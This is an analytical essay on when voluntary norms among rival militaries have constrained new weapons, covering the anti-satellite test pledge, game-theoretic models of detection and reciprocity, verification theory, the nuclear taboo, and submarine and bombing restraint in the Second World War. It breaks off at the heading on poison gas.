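# When Voluntary Norms Among Rival Militaries Have Constrained New Technology

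## What a voluntary military norm is, and how to tell whether it constrained anyone

A voluntary military norm is a shared expectation about how armed forces will behave, which states accept without a legal duty and without anyone to enforce it. Rival powers have accepted such expectations, or something close to them, about submarines, poison gas, warships that meet at sea, laser weapons, missile tests, cyber attacks and, recently, artificial intelligence. A recent case from space shows how hard it is to tell whether these promises changed what the militaries did.

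On 15 November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, Cosmos 1408, with a missile launched from the ground. U.S. Space Command, in *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021), counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from the Earth's surface or an aircraft to strike a satellite. By January 2025, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, 37 other states had made the same promise.

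Since the Russian test, nobody has reported a state destroying a satellite in this way. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found no test or use of such a missile in the year covered by its *2025 Space Threat Assessment* (2025). Altman (2026) reported in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* that China tested a space weapon in October 2026, but fired it from an orbiting satellite. Five years have therefore passed without a reported repeat, more than four of them since the pledge. This record is consistent with the pledge having worked, but equally consistent with states having had little interest in running another test.

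### The forms a promise can take

Political scientists usually define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity". *Norms for Outer Space* (West and Azcárate Ortega, 2022) adopts that definition and adds that states conform for reasons that include a sense of duty, habit and fear of condemnation. A norm does not have to be written down. No government protested when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and free passage through space became accepted practice ten years before a treaty put it in writing.

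A political commitment is more definite than a norm. It is a public promise that is not legally binding and that a state can drop at will, such as the American anti-satellite pledge. A state can support a norm without making the matching commitment. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a United Nations resolution calling on every state to make the pledge, but Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, found that only a fraction of them had made it. Russia and China voted against the resolution. If they have refrained from destructive tests since 2021, they are at most responding to an expectation they openly reject, since they never made the promise.

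A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, usually testing, with no permanent ban. The Secure World Foundation uses the word for the anti-satellite pledge and notes that a state that makes it may still develop the missiles and may even use them in a war. Confidence-building measures are steps such as notifications, hotlines or codes of signals that lower the risk of one side misreading the other. They do not limit the weapons themselves. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, for example, a voluntary arrangement on ballistic missiles, states notify one another before they launch.

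Unlike a voluntary norm, a binding agreement has force in international law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. It is binding because the parties intend it to be. Under the American rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), the parties must intend to be legally bound, but they need not set up a body to settle disputes. The rule's example of a text that carries political weight but imposes no legal duty is the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 declaration on security and cooperation in Europe.

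Diplomats signal whether a text is binding through their choice of words. The United States has stated that it reserves "shall" and "agree" for binding texts and objects to calling anything else an agreement. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists now working on the subject, still uses "agreement" for non-binding texts too. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the Commission's provisional definition of such a text as a written agreement that as such "does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. That definition would not cover the American anti-satellite pledge, because one government announced it on its own. Some texts are mixed. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, mentions two codes of conduct against piracy that are, by their own terms, non-binding except for one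 provision each.

Legal force does not guarantee compliance. In December 2026 Russia told the UN that it would no longer report its military satellites, which Gohd (2026), in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, described as a violation of a 50-year-old agreement. Non-binding texts can still carry strong moral and political incentives to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*.

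Two famous cases of restraint between rivals are therefore not purely voluntary. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, a code of conduct for warships and aircraft that meet on or over the high seas, legally binds both governments. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, binds the states that have joined it. But neither has inspectors or penalties, so both can help show why states keep promises without enforcement.

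The other cases also differ in legal status. Before the Second World War, treaties restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships and banned the use of poison gas in war. A commission of jurists drafted detailed rules for aerial bombing in 1923, but they never came into force. The moratoria on anti-satellite and nuclear tests, the UN norm against cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and the recent declarations on military AI are all political commitments.

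### Four questions to ask of any promise

A voluntary norm constrained a state if the state would have acted differently without it. Suppose a state ran B₁ tests with the norm and would have run B₀ without it. The effect of the norm is B₀ − B₁, but historians can observe only B₁ and must estimate B₀. It helps to ask whether the state could have done what the norm ruled out, whether it wanted to, whether its behaviour changed after the promise, and whether internal records or sacrifices it made to keep the promise show that the promise was the reason.

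The first thing to check is whether a state could have used the weapon, because a state that lacks it gives up nothing by promising not to use it. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with missiles, so for most of the states that made the anti-satellite pledge, a clean record is weak evidence that the pledge constrained them. Somewhat more states could destroy a satellite, though. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that an interceptor built for missile defence has nearly the same parts as an anti-satellite missile. A missile that can carry a payload over a given distance can lift it straight up to about half that distance. (On a flat Earth, a launch speed v gives a greatest range of v²/g and a greatest height of v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to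 gravity.) An interceptor with a range of 2,000 km could therefore reach about 1,000 km, well above the orbits of many satellites. A satellite also follows a path that the attacker can predict, unlike an incoming warhead.

How much a state wants a weapon depends on its military value, meaning what the state thinks it would give up by not using or testing it. For destructive anti-satellite tests, that value seems to be low, at least in Washington. The Secure World Foundation reports strong support for the pledge against such tests in the US Defense Department because everyone knows at once who launched the missile, the debris threatens the attacker's own satellites, and losing one satellite matters less to a country that has hundreds. *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 Lowy Institute commentary, argues more bluntly that the pledge restrains the kind of test that Russia and China have run while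 requiring little sacrifice from America, and that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. It also allows for a Pentagon planner's reply that a weapon nobody can test destructively is hard to trust.

If no state wants to do what a norm forbids, perfect compliance is little evidence that the norm constrained anyone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons tests on the Moon, and every state has complied, but it is hard to name a government that was eager to run one.

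However, a norm can also work by removing the desire to do what it forbids. West and Azcárate Ortega describe a last stage of a norm, internalisation, at which people stop considering the forbidden act an option. An analyst who discards every case in which the military showed no interest would therefore discard the strongest norms along with the empty ones. Dates help to separate them, because if officers had lost interest before anyone proposed the norm, the norm did not cause the loss. The American pledge looks more like a case of this kind. In SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), the foundation welcomed the pledge for making firm what had been "implicit U.S. policy since 2008".

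Another question is whether behaviour changed. The United States had not destroyed a satellite for fourteen years when it made the pledge, so its own conduct shows no change. Worldwide, there have been too few destructive tests to settle much. China ran one in January 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021, or about one every 3.7 years. If tests arrived at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 4.6 years since the pledge would be e^(−4.6/3.7), or about 29 per cent. Governments do not test at random, so this calculation gives only a sense of scale. Still, eleven years passed without a destructive test between the American and Indian ones, before any pledge existed.

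Rivals may also shift their effort to activities the promise does not cover. The Chinese weapon test of October 2026 left no dangerous debris field, according to sources cited in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026), and the United States disclosed in September 2026 that it has weapons of its own in orbit. Both powers are arming in space while avoiding tests that create dangerous debris. A norm against making debris would produce that pattern, but so would a change in weapons technology.

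The remaining question is motive, which is the hardest to prove. One example is the question in the Lowy Institute commentary of why Congress has never turned the American pledge into law. If the Pentagon wanted to avoid legal limits, its officials would probably have testified against them. If lawmakers simply forgot, a handful of them would have backed a bill early on and nothing more would have followed. If the White House preferred a promise it could drop, the public record would also be silent, because nobody has to oppose a bill that no one files. The record therefore can't be used to tell forgetfulness from calculation.

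Stronger evidence that a norm constrained a government is that the government gave something up to follow it, such as by cancelling a working weapon, accepting a battlefield disadvantage or disciplining its own officers for a breach. Governments seldom make such sacrifices to do what they would have done anyway. Open resistance to a limit is also informative. In 1985, according to the Lowy Institute, Congress forbade the American military to test weapons on targets in orbit as long as the Soviet Union refrained from doing so. President Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a 1986 bill that would have extended the ban, which suggests that it restricted something he wanted to keep open. The ban was domestic law rather than a voluntary norm, but similar resistance to a norm would be evidence that the norm constrained someone.

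### What a breach proves

A single violation does not necessarily end a norm. West and Azcárate Ortega point out that even binding customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, does not need perfectly uniform practice, as long as other states condemn violations or the violator denies them. They cite the International Court of Justice, which took this approach to the principle of non-intervention in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986.

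The important evidence is therefore how the violator and other states respond to a breach. A government that denies the act or pleads special circumstances still concedes that there is a rule, although denial is limited evidence because a state may deny an act only to avoid sanctions or retaliation. If the government claims a right to act as it did, and its rivals copy it, the rule is at risk. Silence from other states also weakens the rule. Free passage through space became a norm after Sputnik because states did not object, and silence can make a harmful practice acceptable in the same way. A breach can also help start a norm, as Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test did much to prompt the American pledge against such tests. West and Azcárate Ortega list changes in technology, values and outside conditions among the causes of a norm's decay. The usual sign of collapse is repeated breaches without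 excuse or protest.

### What the records can and cannot show

The kind of evidence available differs from case to case, and each kind answers some of the four questions better than others. Archives are best on motive because they hold the minutes, orders and diaries in which ministers and officers argued over whether to use a weapon. But they open decades late, often on one side only, and officials write with their own reputations in mind. Encounter logs, the reports that ships and aircraft file after meeting a rival, can show whether dangerous manoeuvres became rarer after an agreement. But crews tend to record the other side's faults more carefully than their own, and the number of incidents also depends on how many ships are at sea.

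Seismometers, radars and telescopes can detect an explosion or a cloud of debris even if the government responsible doesn't admit to it. Sensor data don't show why a government acted, however, and can leave it unclear what it did. Tracking data put the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 on a path that lined up with a missile launch from Taiyuan on 31 October 2026, but Altman found no confirmation that the launch was part of the weapons test, and it remains uncertain whether the ground-launched missile was the target or a cover. Governments that know more keep it secret. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) that what happens in orbit "gets classified very quickly".

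Procurement records, meaning budgets, contracts and cancelled programmes, show what a military was willing to pay for, so they are useful evidence of both ability and desire. However, a cancellation that looks like obedience to a norm may have been caused by cost or a design that did not work, and some spending is kept secret. In cyber operations, investigators use forensic evidence such as code, servers and working habits to establish which state carried out an attack. Good forensic work can identify the attacker but seldom reveals who gave the order or why, and an attack that a government considered and decided against leaves no forensic evidence.

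## Why rivals might keep a promise that nobody can enforce: the theory

No court can make a state keep a military promise, so any restraint must come from its rivals or from within the state. Scholars have offered four main explanations. A state may expect its rival to answer a breach in kind. It may never have wanted the weapon much. Both sides may be able to watch each other closely enough that cheating would bring no advantage. Officials may have come to think of the act as wrong. All four can be true of one case, but each implies that a promise will fail under different conditions.

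### Clear lines

Reciprocity is restraint that lasts because each side expects the other to answer a breach in kind. This requires both sides to have the same idea of what a breach is, and wartime enemies can seldom discuss it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, how they might settle on a limit anyway. In what he called tacit bargaining, each side looks for the outcome it expects the other to expect.

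Schelling tried the idea out in informal experiments. In one, two players commanded opposing forces on a map. They could not talk to each other, and each had to draw the line his troops would hold. If the lines overlapped or left a wide gap, the troops would clash. The map showed several roads but only one river, and about two-thirds of the players drew their line along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines.

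Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. He thought this helped to explain why the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. Allowing some gas would have left open how much, where and against whom, and a complete ban avoided those questions. Such a limit is a clear line, simple enough that both sides know at once when it has been crossed. The theory predicts that clear lines will last longer than limits on size or number, and that once a side has crossed one, the fighting will have no obvious place to stop. It also predicts that a limit can survive even if it favours one side. In games that favoured one player, the other often accepted the worse outcome because it was the only one both could identify.

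The Korean War fits this account. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons, and its enemies did not bomb the port of Pusan or the American bases in Japan. Each side therefore still had attacks it could launch in reprisal. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* describes the essence of reprisal as "an action that had been withheld".

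The argument's weakness is that a clear line is easy to find after a war has stopped at it. Schelling wrote that his analysis gave no strong sense of how probable such limits were. Militaries can also often gain by outsmarting a rival, which gives them a reason to cheat that the players in his games did not have.

### How likely detection has to be

Game theorists study the temptation to cheat with the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose whether to hold back. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both hold back. Both cheat if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, a state that cheats may lose its rival's restraint in later rounds.

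Let T be a state's payoff in a round when it cheats undetected, R its payoff when both sides hold back, and P its payoff when neither does, with T > R > P. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight the state gives the next round relative to this one. Let q be the chance that its rival detects a round of cheating. Once cheating is detected, restraint ends for good.

A state that always holds back receives R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). If it cheats for one round and then goes back to holding back, it receives T now. After that it receives R in every round with probability 1−q and P in every round with probability q:

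T + d[(1−q)R + qP]/(1−d)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Subtracting the terms they share leaves T − R ≤ qd(R−P)/(1−d), or

q ≥ (1−d)(T−R) / (d(R−P))

For the promise to hold, the immediate gain from cheating must not exceed the chance of being caught times the future loss that would follow. The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat in every round until its rival notices.

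With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the required q depends only on d, the weight a state gives to future payoffs. At d = 0.9, a detection chance of 0.11 per round is enough, so a state that cares a lot about the future will keep a promise that its rival can barely monitor. At d = 0.6, the chance has to be 0.67, and at d = 0.5, detection must be certain. Below 0.5, a state will break the promise even if its rival is certain to detect it.

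T − R is the weapon's military value. R − P is what the state would lose if restraint collapsed. These amounts usually differ between rivals. For example, a country with hundreds of satellites has more to lose from a series of debris-making tests than a country with five. The condition has to hold for each side separately, so whether a promise lasts depends on the side with the most reason to break it.

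The weight d drops when a government doubts it will survive to the next round. In 1950, American and South Korean troops had retreated to a perimeter around Pusan and seemed close to losing it. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalls that because the landing at Inchon succeeded, nobody learned whether the United States would have used nuclear weapons if the position had become desperate. Reciprocity therefore predicts breaches late in wars and by the losing side, unless the winner can still do that side much greater harm.

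The value of q depends partly on observability, meaning how easily a rival can see whether the promise is being kept, and on attribution, meaning whether the rival can establish which state carried out an act. For a missile strike on a satellite, q is close to 1. It may be lower for a cyber attack, which can be obvious while its author stays unknown. The rival must also be willing to respond, even though ending restraint hurts it too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington typically hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In the formula, a breach that the rival sees and ignores has the same effect as one it never saw.

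### What a state gives up

Sceptics of arms control think military value explains most of the record. The National Institute for Public Policy, which cites the strategist Colin Gray's 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*, rejects the idea that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical". If the sceptics are right, states will promise to forgo only the weapons they don't need, and will break the promise if a weapon becomes useful.

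The formula allows for this view. If T is no greater than R, the required q is zero or less, so the promise holds even if nobody is watching, but it also constrains nobody. Lipson (1991) warned in *Why are some international agreements informal?* against treating every stable shared expectation as cooperation, because it may be "nothing more than unilateral maximizing".

The sceptical argument is weaker when a weapon is valuable to a state that has it alone but harmful to both sides once both have it. In the formula, such a weapon has a high T and a low P. A state can want it badly and still prefer that nobody use it. A state can also accept a limit on something it values because the limit hurts its rival more. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several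 of them at once in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Military value also does not easily explain why two states fail to agree when an agreement would benefit both. The United States and the Soviet Union both saw that a race in anti-satellite weapons could make war more likely. They negotiated over a ban in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but failed each time.

### What a rival can see

The usual explanation for such failures is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state that intends to comply could prove it by letting inspectors in. They argue that states refuse inspections because an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

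In their model, one state can build a weapon in secret, and the other can offer a deal or respond by arming or attacking. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible.

Voluntary norms seldom come with inspectors, so the relevant case is the one in which each side relies on its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman's condition for such a deal, with their discount factor written as d, has the same logic as the formula above:

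d[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ dλ(W−V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given round, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the programme if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined gain from having a deal, W − V is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than if caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the expected gain. The theory predicts that promises without inspection will hold for things that are large, slow to build and easy to recognise.

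The naval limits of the 1920s fit the prediction. The great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard and spies could count the hulls. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, since factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain refused the inspections that a wider agreement would have needed, partly because they would have exposed how small its stocks of war material were.

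Iraq shows how damaging the trade-off can be. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared a coup more than suspicion, with some reason, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide.

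Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies create this problem. They consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one, and how widely it has spread through the armed forces and the economy. A rival needs close inspection if the two uses look alike, but close inspection exposes other secrets if the technology is widespread. Technologies with both features fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. They coded 24 technologies over 29 historical episodes and placed five episodes in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

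Space technology moved into the dead zone as it developed. In 1967, American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting bomb without inspections, and the Outer Space Treaty went ahead. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could either repair it or wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans refused.

Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, but that number deserves some caution because they assigned both the features and the ratings themselves. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, even though the entry records no attempt at an agreement. The two papers differ on a central case, the superpowers' failure to freeze their long-range missiles in 1964 and their success in limiting them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and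 Volpe say the missiles had become easier to recognise because the Soviet Union had moved them into silos that looked nothing like its space-launch sites. Both changes occurred in the same few years, so this case can't separate their effects.

Most of these negotiations concerned what states may own, whereas voluntary norms more often concern what they do. A test or an attack is usually easier to see than a stockpile. The American anti-satellite pledge, for example, forbids an explosion that everyone can detect but does not restrict spacecraft that nobody could classify. Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting conduct for technologies in the dead zone. They expect military AI to fall there too, because the signs of a system's purpose may lie in its source code. The drawback, they note, is that a state can respond only after the damage is done.

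### When officials come to think an act is wrong

Explanations based on reciprocity, military value and information all assume that a state weighs its interests. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) argues that norms can also change what states want. It describes a life cycle that begins when committed individuals and organisations persuade a few governments to adopt a standard. If enough governments join, the norm reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly, largely because they want to look like respectable members of international society. The cycle ends with internalisation, when compliance becomes a habit.

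Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point until about a third of all states have adopted it, and that tipping also depends on support from the states without which the norm would achieve little. The anti-satellite pledge meets neither condition. About a fifth of UN members (38 of 193) have made it, and Russia and China have not.

The nuclear taboo, the belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, is the most famous example of an internalised military norm. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use these weapons against opponents that had none, as in Vietnam. In her account, the taboo made nuclear use damaging for leaders and shaped their idea of how a civilised country behaves. The theory predicts restraint even when the opponent could not retaliate with nuclear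 weapons, and that officials will gradually stop considering the option.

Schelling's lecture contains some of the best evidence that the taboo constrained people. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told colleagues that "we must manage to remove the taboo" from nuclear weapons, which implies that he saw it as an obstacle. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". But by 1964 President Johnson called their use "a political decision of the highest order" and pointed to 19 years in which no nation had used one. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing that would have been useless in a nuclear war.

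Non-use has possible explanations besides the taboo. Schelling thought there were more than enough reasons for non-use in Korea, and did not recall that protecting a tradition was an important one. The Soviet Union also had the bomb from 1949, so an American strike on one of its allies carried some risk of a nuclear reply. Nuclear weapons are also a poor tool against guerrillas. Surveys have since tested the strength of the taboo by asking the public about hypothetical strikes.

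Schelling called the taboo on using nuclear weapons a convention, meaning a clear line that everyone expects everyone else to respect. The difference between a convention and a moral norm would matter most after a breach. One successful use could make nuclear weapons ordinary if people had only expected restraint, but it could strengthen the taboo if they felt revulsion. Schelling considered both outcomes and concluded that nobody knows which would follow.

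In the formula, a norm lowers T. Suppose a government counts the shame of cheating as a loss of 1, so that T falls from 5 to 4. At d = 0.6, the required chance of detection then falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If the government counts the shame as a loss of 2 or more, it has no reason to cheat even if cheating would never be detected.

### Why states choose informal promises

Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that states so often choose forms that make their commitments less credible, given how few ways international law offers to enforce any commitment. Lipson's explanation is that governments can reach informal agreements quickly and quietly, without a fight over ratification, and can easily change or abandon them. A treaty also stakes a country's reputation on compliance, which governments sometimes want to avoid. States use informal agreements for major matters too, as the United States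 and the Soviet Union did to end the Cuban missile crisis.

Lipson's notes on SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the US Senate never ratified, show how an unenforceable promise works. In March 1981, the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did the same. President Reagan, who disliked the treaty, took more than a year to confirm this publicly. In June 1985, he renewed the promise but accused the Soviet Union of breaching the treaty by testing a new missile, and he reserved the right to a proportionate response. He abandoned the limits in 1986. The promise depended openly on reciprocity and was easy for a reluctant president to abandon.

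This account predicts that informal promises will be common where governments are unsure how much they will want a weapon later. It also means that signing one is weak evidence of a state's commitment. Koremenos (2011) noted that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's ideas about informal cooperation.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a state that keeps its promise never looks like a cheater. In practice, radars fail and captains misjudge distances. Suppose that in each round there is a chance f that the rival mistakes compliance for cheating and ends restraint for good. The required chance of detection becomes

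q ≥ f + (1−d+df)(T−R) / (d(R−P))

With the same payoffs, d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the requirement rises from 0.11 to 0.21. Restraint then lasts only 20 rounds on average, even if both sides are honest. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a high rate of false alarms also makes a deal harder to sustain in their own model.

A rival could respond more mildly by suspending restraint for only two rounds. This would reduce the harm from mistakes but also weaken the punishment. Without false alarms and at d = 0.9, the required q would be 0.58 instead of 0.11, so the milder response works only where breaches are easy to see. Confidence-building measures such as hotlines are another way to limit the harm from mistakes, because they lower f without weakening the punishment.

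A deeper misunderstanding occurs when the two sides don't think they are bargaining at all. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, a chapter on the limits of Schelling's theory, points out that his model presupposed a shared process of reaching agreements. A rival may see restraint as weakness, or may not notice it.

The formula has only two players, but other countries can also influence their choices. Allies can press for restraint, as the British prime minister Clement Attlee did when he flew to Washington to urge President Truman not to use nuclear weapons in Korea. Rivals can also cooperate against outsiders. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Two states may then keep a promise for reasons that have little to do with the weapon.

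Punishment works less well with many players. If one state destroys a satellite and another responds by doing the same, the new debris threatens every country with satellites, including those that kept their promise. Each state may also leave the burden of responding to others. And the more states take part, the more likely it is that at least one has a low d or a high T.

Finally, the formula treats each state as a single decision-maker. Dulles wanted to get rid of the nuclear taboo, while a decade later the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was building up conventional forces so that the United States could avoid using nuclear weapons. The country's interests had changed less than its officials had. Armed services also have their own preferences. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro traces wartime restraint to each service's established way of fighting, a claim that researchers can test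 against the archives of the two world wars.

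## Restraint in the two world wars: submarines, bombing and poison gas

Between the world wars, governments condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and poison gas as inhumane. By the first weeks of the Second World War, Britain and Germany had both promised to avoid all three. The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed within about a year, but neither country used gas against the other before Germany surrendered.

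Legro (1995), in *Cooperation under Fire*, used German, British, American and Soviet documents to explain why the outcomes differed. He called a service's established way of fighting its organisational culture. He argued that a service that had planned around a forbidden weapon pushed its government towards using it, while a service that disliked the weapon helped to keep the promise not to use it.

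### Submarines and merchant ships

The submarine rules were binding. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had brought the passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats on the open sea did not count as a place of safety. The major powers reaffirmed the rules in the London Protocol of 1936, which Germany joined the same year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) class the rules among the limits that states found hard to obey in practice. Submarines depend on staying hidden, and surfacing to search a ship exposed them to aircraft and guns.

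Hitler nevertheless ordered his submarines to obey. Germany's unrestricted campaign in the First World War had helped bring the United States into it, and he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and America. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 sank the British liner Athenia, and 112 people died. Its captain, Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, doubts that bad visibility explains the mistake, because the evening was clear and the submarine came close enough to see the liner's lifeboats and that it had no guns. Hitler and the head of the navy could not believe that a German submarine was responsible, but Karl Dönitz, who had trained the submarine crews to attack trade aggressively, thought one might be.

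Britain treated the sinking as deliberate. It armed its merchant ships and had them report submarines by radio, which made it more dangerous for submarines to stop and search them. German submariners cited the British measures when they asked for looser rules, and by October 1939 they were attacking British shipping largely without restriction. Britain did the same to German shipping from the spring of 1940.

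A German naval staff paper of 22 September 1939 suggested a way round the rules. The leadership would silently approve attacks on darkened ships in waters where only British vessels sailed, and captains would write in their logs that they had mistaken the victims for warships. At the Nuremberg trials, Dönitz testified that a staff officer had written the paper and that the navy never issued it as an order, but his biographer Peter Padfield held that it described official policy. If Padfield is right, the logs are poor evidence of what captains intended. The paper also suggests that the rules still had some influence, since its author wanted to hide the breaches from neutral countries.

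British submarines behaved differently at first. On 12 December 1939, the submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen, surfaced and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. Salmon's captain reported that he had considered himself "bound by international law". But Britain had less to gain from sinking merchant ships without warning, because its surface fleet had already cleared much of Germany's trade from the seas.

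The United States abandoned the rules on its first day of war. On 7 December 1941, a few hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations, Harold Stark, ordered the navy to "execute unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan". American planners had discussed such a campaign earlier that year, so the order was more than retaliation. Japan imported its oil and much of its raw material by sea, whereas the United States relied far less on shipping that Japanese submarines could reach. America therefore had much to gain from breaking the rules and little to lose if Japan broke them too. In 1946, the Nuremberg judges declined to base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law, partly because the American navy had fought the same way in the Pacific.

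### Bombing cities

The earliest limit on air attack was a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons, which governments agreed to in 1899. Scharre and Lamberth explain that the delegates worried about a new vehicle that could cross battle lines and bombard undefended cities. Governments gave up little by agreeing, because balloons were still hard to steer and aim. By 1907, when a second conference renewed the ban, airships and aeroplanes looked more useful, and Germany and France did not sign the renewal. The conference also prohibited attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means". In August 1914, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later made 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people.

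In 1923, the commission of jurists tried to write more precise rules, but governments never adopted them. Under these rules, aircraft were to spare a military target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front line, however, they could attack if the target was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Both tests were matters of degree, so a pilot and the people under his bombs could easily disagree about whether he had complied. Factories, ports and railway stations also stood in or near cities, and bombs of the time were very inaccurate.

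On 1 September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers to declare publicly that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. German aircraft were already attacking Poland, and they bombed Warsaw heavily later that month. Germany argued that Warsaw was a defended city and so fell outside the pledge. Historians still disagree about whether that argument is valid for Warsaw or for Rotterdam, which Germany bombed on 14 May 1940.

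The pledge held between Britain and Germany until Germany invaded France and the Low Countries in May 1940. On the night of 11–12 May, British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach in western Germany. The historian H. W. Koch suggested that Bomber Command, the Royal Air Force's bombing arm, had acted on its own authority. The evidence is inconclusive, but cabinet minutes show little irritation when the air minister reported further raids on 15 May. The government officially approved bombing in Germany that day.

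Germany had said it would show restraint only if Britain did, yet it did not retaliate in kind. According to General Warlimont's later account, Hitler attributed the raids to someone panicking during the Battle of France.

On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers sent to attack aircraft factories and oil refineries about 20 miles east of London missed their targets and bombed the city, killing four people. Hitler, who had forbidden attacks on London, was furious and sent the crews to the infantry. On 25 August, Prime Minister Winston Churchill called for retaliation, and about 100 British bombers set off for Berlin. Germany began mass raids on London on 7 September.

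Hitler's punishment of the crews is good evidence that he wanted the limit on bombing London to hold in August, whatever his reasons. Churchill's motives are harder to establish. The raid was so small that he had reason to suspect a mistake. On 8 July, he had written that only an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers on Germany could defeat Hitler, and on 20 July he had asked about bombing Berlin if Germany attacked London, giving 1 September as a planning date.

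The political scientist George Quester suggested that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw German attacks away from Britain's hard-pressed fighter bases and onto London. Legro finds little direct evidence for this, and the fighter force was not yet under its worst strain on 24 August. The claim that Britain knew from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London rests on an uncorroborated interview by David Irving, whom a British judge found in 2000 to have deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. Surviving papers show that Churchill wanted to be able to bomb Berlin, but not whether he would have done so without the raid on London.

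### Poison gas

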